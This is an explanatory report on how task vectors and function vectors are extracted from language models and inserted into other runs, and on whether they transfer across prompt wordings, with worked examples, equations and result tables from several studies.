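# Do task vectors carry over between languages, images and prompt formats?

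## How a task vector is extracted and inserted

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers copy from a language model while it processes a prompt that specifies a task. When they insert those numbers into another run of the same model, on a prompt with no examples or instruction, the model often performs the task. The work grew out of research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt with no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported such vectors independently. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name from earlier work in which a "task vector" was a direction in the space of a model's weights. In this report, it always refers to activations, the temporary values a model computes while it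 processes a text.

Suppose a vector is extracted from prompts like "hot → cold". If it also produces opposites when the question is worded differently, written in French, or paired with a picture, it seems to encode something like the relation "opposite of". If it works only on prompts that resemble its source, it encodes something shallower. Most of the disagreement in this literature comes from procedural details, because researchers use the same name for several different objects and insert them in different ways.

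### An antonym prompt inside the model

In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, happy → sad, tall →", each worked pair is a demonstration and "tall" is the query. The expected continuation is "short".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, here roughly one for each word, comma and arrow. Every token gets a vector of its own, 4,096 numbers long in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that both groups used. This vector then passes through the model's layers (GPT-J has 28), and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the hidden state at the last token after layer $\ell$ is

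$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that works on each token separately and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-J has 16 of them in each layer, so 448 in all.

The model predicts the next word from the final hidden state at the last token, which in this prompt is an arrow. The arrow itself carries no information about opposites, so attention heads have to bring that information from the three pairs. Somewhere in the middle layers, the hidden state at the last arrow should therefore contain information about the task. It will also contain information about "tall", which makes the task harder to isolate.

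### Hendel et al.: replacing the hidden state

Hendel and colleagues start from a hypothesis about how the computation divides. Early layers turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and later layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ the part that infers the task and $f$ the part that carries it out. If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to cut the run in two at some layer $L$ and carry nothing across the cut except $\theta$. They do it like this:

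1. They swap the real query for an unrelated dummy word, such as "plum", and run the model on the demonstrations, the dummy and the final arrow. Without this step $\theta$ would contain information about the very word they want to test. (They also tried blocking attention to the query, and accuracy was poor.)
2. They copy the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the hidden-state task vector.
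3. They start a fresh run on "tall →" alone. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the later layers cannot go back to them.
4. At layer $L$ they overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

The prompt in step 3 is called zero-shot because it has a query but no demonstrations. They chose the layer $L$ by trying every layer on a development set and keeping the best one. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models.

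The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the same model reached with demonstrations in its prompt, while zero-shot runs without the vector reached only 10 to 20%. For antonyms in LLaMA 13B, accuracy was 19% with neither vector nor demonstrations, 74% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations. The vector did much worse than demonstrations in some cases. For English-to-French translation in Pythia 2.8B, accuracy was 60% with demonstrations and 28% with the vector.

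In a second experiment, the target prompt contained demonstrations of one task, and the inserted vector came from another. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other conflicting pairs, the output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the inserted vector can override the demonstrations in the prompt, at least for tasks this simple.

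### Todd et al.: summing the outputs of selected heads

Todd and colleagues began similarly. They averaged the last-token hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot runs of GPT-J at layer 12, which produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. A hidden state combines everything the model has computed so far at that position, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task and left out the rest.

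The first step is a mean output for each head. For a task $t$ they take 100 prompts $P_t$ with ten demonstrations each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly, and average what the head adds at the last token:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The words differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly loses them. It keeps what the prompts share, which includes both the task and the template.

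Next come corrupted prompts, in which the same answers appear against the wrong inputs: "hot → sad, big → cold, happy → small, tall →". The format is intact and so is the stock of answer words, but nothing in the prompt now connects inputs to outputs in a regular way. The researchers run the model on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace the output of one head with its mean from the clean prompts, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises. Copying an activation from one run into another to measure its effect goes by the name of activation patching, and the rise is the head's causal indirect effect:

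$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $\tilde{p}$.

An example with invented numbers: on the corrupted prompt above, the model gives "short" a probability of 0.05. With one head patched, the probability is 0.13. The indirect effect of that head on that prompt is 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08. On a second corrupted antonym prompt the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.12, an effect of 0.02, so the mean for antonyms is 0.05. If the same head has a mean effect of 0.01 on a country-to-capital task, and these are the only two tasks, its average indirect effect is 0.03. In general,

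$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left[ \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks and $\tilde{P}_t$ the corrupted prompts for each. For GPT-J the real calculation covered 18 tasks with 25 corrupted prompts apiece. The largest average effect of any head was about 0.053, so no single head restores a task on its own.

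The ten heads with the highest averages form the set $\mathcal{A}$ for GPT-J (a different use of the letter from Hendel's). Larger models get more, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. These heads sit mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend chiefly to the answers in the demonstrations: "cold", "small", "sad". The function vector is the sum of their mean outputs for the task, and it goes into the residual stream by addition:

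$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

By default, Todd and colleagues add the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers (layer 9 in GPT-J). Adding it in late layers has almost no effect, apparently because subsequent layers must carry out the computation it triggers.

Two features of this method matter for any claim about abstraction. First, the score averages over tasks, so every task uses the same set of heads and only the mean outputs differ. This could exclude a head that matters only for antonyms, although the per-task scores in GPT-J look fairly consistent. Second, the corrupted prompts share their format and answer words with the clean ones, so the score favours heads that restore the pairing of inputs with outputs. But the function vector adds up the whole mean output of each chosen head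 and subtracts nothing, so it can also contain traces of the template or of likely answers. A later form, the concept vector, selects heads by how similarly they represent a relation across prompt formats.

Todd and colleagues reported accuracy on six tasks, antonyms among them, for two sorts of target prompt:

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations, no vector | With function vector | Zero-shot, no vector | With function vector |
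|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These are shares of only the queries that the model already answers correctly when given ten proper demonstrations. The vector does much better when the target prompt contains shuffled demonstrations, because they already show the format and the candidate answers, which leaves less for the vector to supply.

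A task vector can be extracted without averaging over many prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, sum the head outputs from a single prompt. They then restrict attention so that the last token can draw on only one demonstration and the query, which gives a smaller vector for each demonstration. A weighted sum of these vectors comes close to the full vector, with a mean cosine of at least 0.925 in Gemma-2-2B (1 would mean the same direction). Each demonstration, such as "hot → cold" or "big → small", therefore contributes part of the full vector.

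### Why replacing and adding differ

Replacing the hidden state discards what the target run had computed at the last token. As an invented example, suppose the hidden state at the arrow after "tall" is (3, 1), where the 3 encodes information about the query, and the inserted vector is (0, 4). Replacement leaves (0, 4), so the later layers have to retrieve "tall" again from its own token, which is still in the prompt. Addition gives (3, 5), which keeps the information about the query.

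When a hidden state is replaced, the new one already has a natural size because it is a complete hidden state from another run. But a vector added to a hidden state can be too small to have any effect, or so large that it drowns out the existing information. Many researchers therefore multiply the added vector by a scaling factor $\alpha$ and try several values.

Hendel's 80 to 90% and the 57.5% for GPT-J in the table do not show that replacing works better, because the experiments differ in several ways. They used different tasks and word lists. Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer, while Todd and colleagues used a fixed one and discarded queries that the model gets wrong. The starting points are also far apart. In Hendel's antonym data, GPT-J already gave the right answer in 43% of plain zero-shot runs. A fair test would insert the same vector both ways, at the same layer and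 on the same words.

Addition also works with a vector that needs no selection of heads. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, averages the last-token hidden state over 15 prompts with correct demonstrations, averages it again over 15 zero-shot prompts, and subtracts:

$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell^{\text{pos}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell^{\text{neg}}\right], \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, d_\ell$$

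Nadaf calls this a function vector too, but it comes from whole hidden states, so "mean-difference vector" is the clearer name. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, so what is left depends on the negative set. With zero-shot negatives, the difference includes both the task and any general effect of having demonstrations in the prompt.

The vector also depends on the choice of negative example. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) uses a negative example with the same question-and-answer frame as the positive one, but with a random string of one to five words in place of the answer, so the frame should largely cancel out. That study also adds its vector at every layer and every token, which is a much larger intervention than adding it once at one position. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context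 learning* (2025) describes a hybrid method that takes hidden states at the arrows, as Hendel and colleagues do, but averages them over many prompts and adds the result, as Todd and colleagues did in their first experiment.

### Measuring transfer

Each experiment takes a vector from an extraction prompt and inserts it into a target prompt. It tests transfer when the two prompts differ in some stated respect. Taking a vector from "hot → cold" prompts and inserting it after "The opposite of tall is" tests transfer across wording. Swapping the English words for French ones in only one of the prompts tests transfer across languages. The original experiments already went from a prompt with demonstrations to one without, but they usually kept the same template.

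The most direct way to measure a task vector's effect is to insert it and record how often the model answers correctly, or how much the correct answer's probability rises. These results mean little without baselines. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed when it beats zero-shot accuracy and comes close to accuracy with demonstrations. A test of transfer also needs results for the same vector on prompts that match its source language, modality or format, because a vector that hardly works there can't be expected to work elsewhere.

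Results also depend on which layers and scaling factors researchers try, and a vector can seem not to transfer because it was tested at the wrong layer. Wang and Nadaf both report the best result over a range of layers and scaling factors. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, keep Todd's fixed depth for their main results. In one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors extracted from instructions did badly at that depth, and the researchers suspect the depth was the reason.

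A second approach leaves behaviour aside and compares the vectors themselves. Researchers extract one vector from each kind of prompt and compute the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Length plays no part in it.

Researchers can also compare the components that the vectors came from. Davidson and colleagues rank all heads by indirect effect, once for demonstrations and once for written instructions, and count how many heads are in the top 20 of both lists. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 of a head on average (20 × 20 / 1,024). Four shared heads would be only a fifth of the list but about ten times as many as expected by chance.

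These measurements can conflict. In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers. The later layers use the first to produce opposites and ignore the second, which is a trace of the prompt's format. Arrow prompts give $u = (1, 5)$ and question prompts give $v = (1, -5)$. These vectors are almost exactly opposed, with a cosine of −24/26, or about −0.92, yet adding either one has the same effect on the answer. A pure format vector, $w = (0, 5)$, has a cosine of 0.98 with $u$ but does nothing for the task. Head overlap may not match either the cosine or the effect on the answer. Two different heads may write the same vector, which gives no overlap and a cosine of 1, or one head may write quite different vectors for two kinds of prompt.

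Cosine similarity also predicts transfer poorly for real vectors. Nadaf compared mean-difference vectors across eight templates for each of 12 tasks in six models. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer accuracy. In base Llama-3.1-8B alone, 4,616 cases had a cosine above 0.80 and a transfer accuracy below 0.40 (the count must include multiple layers, since the design has only 672 template pairs per model). Some of those failures may come from vectors that were weak even in their own template. Still, the cosine between two vectors, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether one can replace the other.

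## Does the vector hold a relation or a list of likely answers?

Suppose inserting a vector makes GPT-J answer "short" after "tall". The vector may encode the relation "opposite of", but several simpler kinds of information would produce the same answer. The results we should expect in a new setting depend on which of these the vector encodes.

Todd and colleagues favour the view that the vector holds a relation. They compare a function vector to a function reference in a computer program, which calls the code for a task but doesn't contain it. If they are right, an antonym vector should still work in a new language or prompt format, provided the model can do the task there. It should lead the model to produce "petit" after the French word "grand", and to favour the letter of the option that holds the opposite in a multiple-choice question.

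A vector could also just raise the probability of words that are often answers, such as "cold", "small" and "short". The model would then pick the right one, because "tall" alone already makes "short" more likely than "cold". The vector would therefore seem to work on new English words. But it would still raise the probability of English words when the prompt is in French, and of whole words when a multiple-choice question calls for a letter.

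The vector may instead carry only the form of the answer, such as a single French word with nothing before it. It would then help wherever the target prompt already makes the relation clear, and a vector from any other task with the same answer form would help equally. GPT2-Medium, a small model studied in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), answers a question about the capital of Poland with "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", when the expected answer is "Warsaw" alone. Inserting a vector from another capital-city question raised accuracy on such prompts from 5.6% to 33.0%. Because the question already names the relation, much of that gain may come from the change in answer format.

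The last candidate is a signal that selects a task the model learned in training. This idea comes from research on prompts. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping. They used 16 classification datasets and three kinds of demonstration. The first kind had correct labels. The second had labels drawn at random from the right set, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative", and the model could only rely on recognising the task. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, and assigned them differently in every prompt, so the model had to learn the mapping from the demonstrations.

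With random labels, accuracy stayed above chance but hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with correct labels. Models evidently both recognize familiar tasks and learn new mappings. If a task vector carries only the recognition part, it should still work for opposites in French but fail for a mapping that exists only in the prompt. For a familiar task like antonyms, this account and the relation account predict nearly the same results.

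Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, look for the same division among attention heads. A model scores each possible next word by comparing the final hidden state with an output vector for that word. Yang and colleagues call a head a recognition head if its output has a large component in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors, such as those for "positive" and "negative". A learning head's output points towards the correct label within that space and away from the other labels. They argue that task vectors work because recognition heads move the hidden state of a zero-shot run towards the labels.

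That is close to the answer-vocabulary account, which is plausible for sentiment classification because the whole vocabulary is two words. Antonyms have thousands of possible answers, so making all of them more likely would do little to pick out the right one. The recognition score is also designed to find label words, so a head that writes something more abstract would score low.

### Decoding the vector into words

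To check for a list of likely answers, Todd and colleagues passed each function vector through the model's decoder, the final step that turns a hidden state into probabilities for some 50,000 tokens. The top five tokens for the capitals vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the vector for plurals gave plural nouns. The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which look more like words about reversal than a list of answers. The English-to-French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments, yet it produced correct translations for 44.7% of the test words.

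Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors from LLaMA 13B and found words that describe the task, though none of these words had appeared in the prompts. The vector for "previous letter" gave "alphabet" and "preceding", among others, and one for French-to-English translation gave "English". This is suggestive, but the translation list also includes "Mason" and "Santi", and it is easy to pick out the relevant words after seeing the list.

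Decoding a task vector may produce answer words whatever else the vector contains. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows this in a simplified linear model, where the first half of each hidden state stores the input and the second half stores the output. A task vector in this model is a weighted mixture of the demonstrations, so its second half is a mixture of their answers. The final layer reads only that half, so decoding reveals the answers and misses the mixture of inputs. Failing to find answers by decoding is also inconclusive, since Nadaf reports vectors that steer a model without decoding to its answers. The same cautions apply to vision-language studies that use decoding.

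### Rebuilding the vector from its words

Todd and colleagues then asked whether the decoded words are enough to make a working vector. They took the distribution $Q_t = D(v_t)$ that the decoder $D$ produces from a function vector $v_t$, kept only the $k$ most probable tokens, and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same thing:

$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_{v} \, \mathrm{CE}\left(Q_{tk},\, D(v)\right)$$

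CE is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The search got very close to the target distributions. They inserted the rebuilt vectors into zero-shot prompts and compared their accuracy with the original's:

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
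| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, a vector that promotes the same top 100 words in the same proportions does almost nothing. Capitals are the exception, perhaps because there are only about 200 countries and 100 tokens cover many of the answers. (That 58.1% varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 18.5 points.)

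The last column is harder to interpret. Todd and colleagues take the shortfall as evidence that the vector contains something beyond its vocabulary. But 50,000 probabilities nearly determine the direction of a vector with a few thousand entries, so this version should work about as well as the original whether or not the vector contains anything else. The shortfall may come from the small remaining mismatch or from a difference in length. These models rescale a hidden state to a standard size before decoding it, so two vectors of very different lengths can decode to similar probabilities but have different effects when added to a run. The evidence against the vocabulary account is in the 100-token column.

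A further test compares the words in the vector with the words it promotes in use. For each token $w$, Todd and colleagues measured the change in log-probability on insertion:

$$\Delta(w) = \log f(p \mid h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t)[w] - \log f(p)[w]$$

With "South Africa" as the query, the capital-city vector raised "Pret", the first piece of "Pretoria", by 4.7. It raised "London", one of the top tokens decoded from the vector itself, by only 1.3. If these are natural logarithms, the first is about a 110-fold increase and the second less than fourfold. With "Syria" as the query, "Damascus" gained the most. With "static" as the query, the antonym vector raised "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" by about 4, but raised "counterpart", a word decoded from the vector itself, by 0.4.

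A fixed list of answers can't produce this result. The measure subtracts each word's log-probability before insertion, which removes the association the model already had between South Africa and Pretoria, so a fixed list would favour the same words for every query. But these few examples don't establish which relation the vector carries. Johannesburg, Durban and Kimberley also rose by about 4 for South Africa, as did Raqqa and Aleppo for Syria, so "a city in" fits these numbers at least as well as "the capital of".

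In one of Hendel's conflicting-task experiments, the demonstrations picked the last item of a list, but the inserted vector came from prompts that picked the first. The model usually gave the first item. Both items come from the same list, so a preference for certain words could not explain the switch.

### Word-vector offsets

Another possibility is that the vector holds a relation, but a very simple one. Older language systems gave each word one fixed vector, and in many of them the difference between the vectors for "Poland" and "Warsaw" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "China" and "Beijing". A task vector might be a difference of this kind, called an offset, which later layers pass on to the output unchanged.

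Antonyms are a counterexample, as Todd and colleagues point out. If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gives "small", and adding it to "small" gives "big", then

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; 2v = 0$$

and the offset is zero. The proof assumes that the sum lands exactly on the answer, whereas a model only needs the right word to score highest, so it leaves some room for an approximate offset.

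Their experiment with "next item" and "previous item" closes most of that gap. They extracted one vector for each task from sequences that included days, months and letters. Given "Sunday", GPT-J without a vector repeated "Sunday"; with the "next" vector it answered "Monday", and with the "previous" vector "Saturday". Suppose each vector only added a fixed boost $b_d$ to the score of each day $d$, whatever the query. Let $s(q,d)$ be the model's own score for day $d$ after query $q$. For the next day to beat the previous one on all seven queries, we need

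$$\sum_q \left[s(q, q{+}1) + b_{q+1}\right] > \sum_q \left[s(q, q{-}1) + b_{q-1}\right]$$

Over the full week, each day is the next day once and the previous day once, so the total boosts on the two sides cancel. That leaves only the model's own scores, which can't favour both directions. Fixed boosts, whether from an offset or a list of answers, therefore can't make both tasks work on all seven days. The published accuracies pool days with other sequences, so they don't show whether both vectors do.

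The effect of a function vector nearly vanishes when it is added in late layers, starting about two-thirds of the way through the model. This is also evidence against the vector being just a list of likely answers, because an offset that acts directly on the output should still work in those layers.

Merullo and colleagues found something that does resemble an offset, in the later layers of GPT2-Medium. They decoded the hidden state at every layer as the model answered a question about Poland's capital. The top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and became "Warsaw" at layer 19, when the feedforward block, the part of a layer that works on each token separately, added its output. They saved that output and used it to replace the feedforward outputs in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a nonsense string that repeated "table mug free China". The string doesn't mention capitals, but on average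 the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place in the model's ranking. The correct answer came first in 21.3% of cases for capitals, 53.5% for capitalising words and 7.8% for the past tense.

So a single vector addition can apply a relation in an unrelated context, but not reliably. In GPT-J, the method worked well only for capitalising. GPT2-Medium also did not show the same switch from query to answer when several inputs share an answer, such as when many people have the same nationality.

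The two mechanisms may be parts of the same computation, though neither experiment tests this. The switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" happens about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, which is also where function vectors stop working. Attention heads could supply the task in the middle layers, and feedforward blocks could then carry it out, using something close to an offset for relations that pair words one to one.

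### Month vectors that perform the wrong task

An informal study, posted on an online forum in 2026, shows how a vector can pass the usual checks and still perform the wrong task. The study used Llama-3.2-3B and twelve tasks of the form "move forward by $k$ months", so that for $k = 3$ the demonstrations read "March → June" and "April → July". It tested whether the twelve vectors lie on a circle, as the model's representations of the months do, and found that they don't. All twelve vectors shared one component, which made up 80 to 95% of each, and the number of months added only a small correction. The study's explanation is that the shared component comes from the month names in the prompts, though it would also include the question-and-answer template.

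To separate the operation from the names, they extracted control vectors from prompts that used only some of the months, keeping the operation and the number of demonstrations the same. These vectors seemed consistent and effective. Two vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and even the worst set raised average zero-shot accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

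But the controls from the four smallest sets mostly made the model name a month adjacent to the query, whatever $k$ was. The margin used to measure this is the share of answers that were correct minus the share that named an adjacent month. It excludes shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where an adjacent month is correct or nearly so.

| Months used for extraction | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, worst shift | Margin with vector |
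|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The average accuracy hid the failure. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, the average would be 0.25, almost exactly what the worst set achieved. Since the answers depended on the query, these vectors carried a relation rather than a list of the months they had come from, but the relation was "next to" instead of the demonstrated one.

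The study covers one model and one family of tasks, and only Todd's extraction method gave vectors that performed the intended shifts at all. The study attributes the failures to the low number of distinct months. But each set that failed was also an unbroken run of months, and the nine-month set was not, so either difference could be responsible. The result deserves less weight than the published experiments, but the problem it exposes would affect any of them that reports only average accuracy.

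### Controls for a transfer experiment

A vector that raises accuracy after a move to French, or to a new question format, could do so on several of these accounts. A few controls would narrow them down:

- Insert a vector from another task with the same kind of answers in the same format. "Next item" and "previous item" make a good pair, and a synonym vector would serve for antonyms. If both vectors help equally, the gain comes from the vocabulary or the format.
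- Extract a second vector from shuffled demonstrations, and count only what the original achieves beyond it.
- Sort the wrong answers by type. If "grand" yields the English word "small", the relation has transferred but the answer is still in the source language. An unrelated French word would suggest that only the language came across.
- Extract from many distinct words, test on others, and score separately the queries where an easier rule gives a different answer.
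- Set the threshold for success with real vectors whose task labels have been swapped. In the month study, thresholds from random numbers were roughly 150 times lower than those from swapped vectors on two tests and 100 times higher on another.
- Include a rule with arbitrary labels, such as 7 for animals and 3 for tools. The model can't have stored that assignment in training, so a vector that carries it to new words must do more than select a familiar task.

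## Rewording the prompt and replacing examples with an instruction

Todd and colleagues extracted their function vectors from prompts in a single template, which puts "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. The smallest change from those prompts is a zero-shot prompt, which uses the same template without examples. The accuracies given earlier for the six main tasks, 57.5% in GPT-J and 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, come from such prompts. For another 34 tasks, the accuracies were 46.1% and 74.2%. Because the zero-shot prompts keep the "Q:" and "A:" labels, these results don't show whether the vector depends on them.

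### New labels and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues inserted the GPT-J vectors into prompts built from 20 other templates that changed only the labels and punctuation, such as "input: tall output:", "tall →" and "x: tall f(x):". None of these names the task. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. With shuffled demonstrations in the prompt, the averages were 76.2% and 32.3%. They call these results similar to those in the original template, but the vector's zero-shot gain fell from 52 points to about 34.

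They also tried ordinary sentences. They added the vector at the last token of the sentence and again at every token the model then generated, and they counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within five new tokens. These are the accuracies with the vector, where x stands for the query:

| Sentence | Antonym | Capitalise | Past tense | Plural | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2% | 94.3% | 49.3% | 82.9% | 51.2% |
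| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7% | 84.5% | 67.2% | 72.2% | 41.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1% | 76.1% | 16.1% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 46.0% | 97.8% | 55.8% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7% | 81.5% | 57.2% | 77.0% | 44.2% |

Without the vector, accuracy was at most 2.7% on every task except capitalising, where it ranged from 3.7% to 12.5%.

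The "synonym" sentence is the best test of what the vector holds. It asks for a word with the same meaning, yet with the antonym vector GPT-J gave the opposite about half the time, completing the sentence about "erroneous" with "correct". A vector that carried only the form of the answer would have left the model to produce a synonym. Here the words of the prompt point away from the task, so the relation has to come from the vector. (The 52.7% varied by 11 points between runs, much more than the other antonym results.)

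For capitals, the researchers used sentences about travel and gave the model ten tokens to name the capital. After "A couple of years ago I visited x, and", the capital appeared 56.7% of the time with the vector and 3.9% without it. In one example, GPT-J continued a sentence about a visit to Italy with "I was in Rome". After "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", the capital appeared 70.4% of the time with the vector and 23.2% without it. The baseline is higher for this sentence because a place name naturally comes next.

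Some of these scores are higher than in the vector's own template. Plurals reached 82.9% in one sentence but 47.0% in zero-shot prompts with "Q:" and "A:". This difference is not evidence that the vector generally works better in sentences.

The natural-text test is easier to pass because it adds the vector at every new token and gives the model several chances to produce the answer. Repeated addition may also explain why GPT-J, with the English-to-French vector added, sometimes translated the whole sentence after translating the word. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the one-word task in its demonstrations.

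### Eight wordings for each task

Nadaf tested rewording on a larger scale in a single-author preprint from April 2026. The study covers 12 tasks with eight templates each, in four styles: natural sentences ("The opposite of tall is"), code-like notation ("antonym(tall) ="), questions, and formal labels ("Antonym relation: tall maps to"). Extracting a vector from one template and inserting it into another gives 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs per task, or 672 in total. Nadaf ran these on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 4,032 pairs overall. The models were the base and instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests) versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

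These are the mean-difference vectors described earlier, but the paper describes the subtracted prompts somewhat inconsistently. According to the methods section, they contain 15 incorrect demonstrations, while the background section says they involve no in-context learning. If both sets of prompts use the same template, as Nadaf's notation implies, the subtraction removes much of the effect of the template's wording before any test of transfer.

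The table gives the results for base Llama-3.1-8B. The last column, calculated from the other columns, is the share of the vector's gain over the zero-shot baseline that remains when the template changes.

| Task | No vector | Vector from same template | Vector from another template | Five demonstrations, no vector | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.76 | 102% |
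| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 0.88 | 111% |
| Object to colour | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.49 | 102% |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.84 | 94% |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 0.26 | 91% |
| Capitalise | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.86 | 81% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 0.96 | 75% |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 0.58 | 74% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 0.86 | 35% |

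The other three tasks were naming a word's category, spelling a word backwards and reversing the sentiment of a text. In this model, the vectors barely worked on these tasks even in their own template.

For most tasks, changing the template lowers accuracy only slightly. The exception is English-to-Spanish, where accuracy drops from 0.833 to 0.656. Since the model scores 0.56 with no vector, the change removes about two thirds of the vector's benefit. Nadaf attributes the drop to a few templates that yield weak vectors. A vector's accuracy in its own template correlates strongly with its accuracy in others (0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model), and Nadaf concludes that vectors fail to transfer mainly because they were poorly extracted. If that correlation pools all the tasks, however, much of it may only reflect that some tasks are easier than others.

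Nadaf then compared transfer between two templates of the same style with transfer between styles. None of the six models showed a significant difference. In base Llama, the averages were 0.417 within a style and 0.428 across styles. The reported statistics for that model imply a standard error of about 0.03, so a within-style advantage of more than about 0.04 is unlikely, although this calculation treats overlapping pairs of templates as independent.

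But exact wording still matters a great deal within a style, and averages over styles hide this variation. When base Llama had to capitalise a word, the vector scored 0.00 in the template "{X} in uppercase is" and 0.90 in "The uppercase version of {X} is", where {X} stands for the query. Both templates count as natural sentences, and each vector was tested in the template it came from. For antonyms, seven templates scored between 0.60 and 0.92, but "{X} has the opposite meaning of" scored 0.10.

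The cosine between two vectors hardly predicts whether one will work in the other's template. An earlier study by Nadaf, with only three tasks, found a correlation of −0.572 between cosine and transfer accuracy, which suggested that more similar vectors transferred worse. With 12 tasks, the correlation lay between −0.199 and +0.126, depending on the model, though a few individual tasks departed from this pattern. For object colours in instruction-tuned Mistral, for example, it was +0.589. The task alone accounted for 40 to 59% of the variation in transfer.

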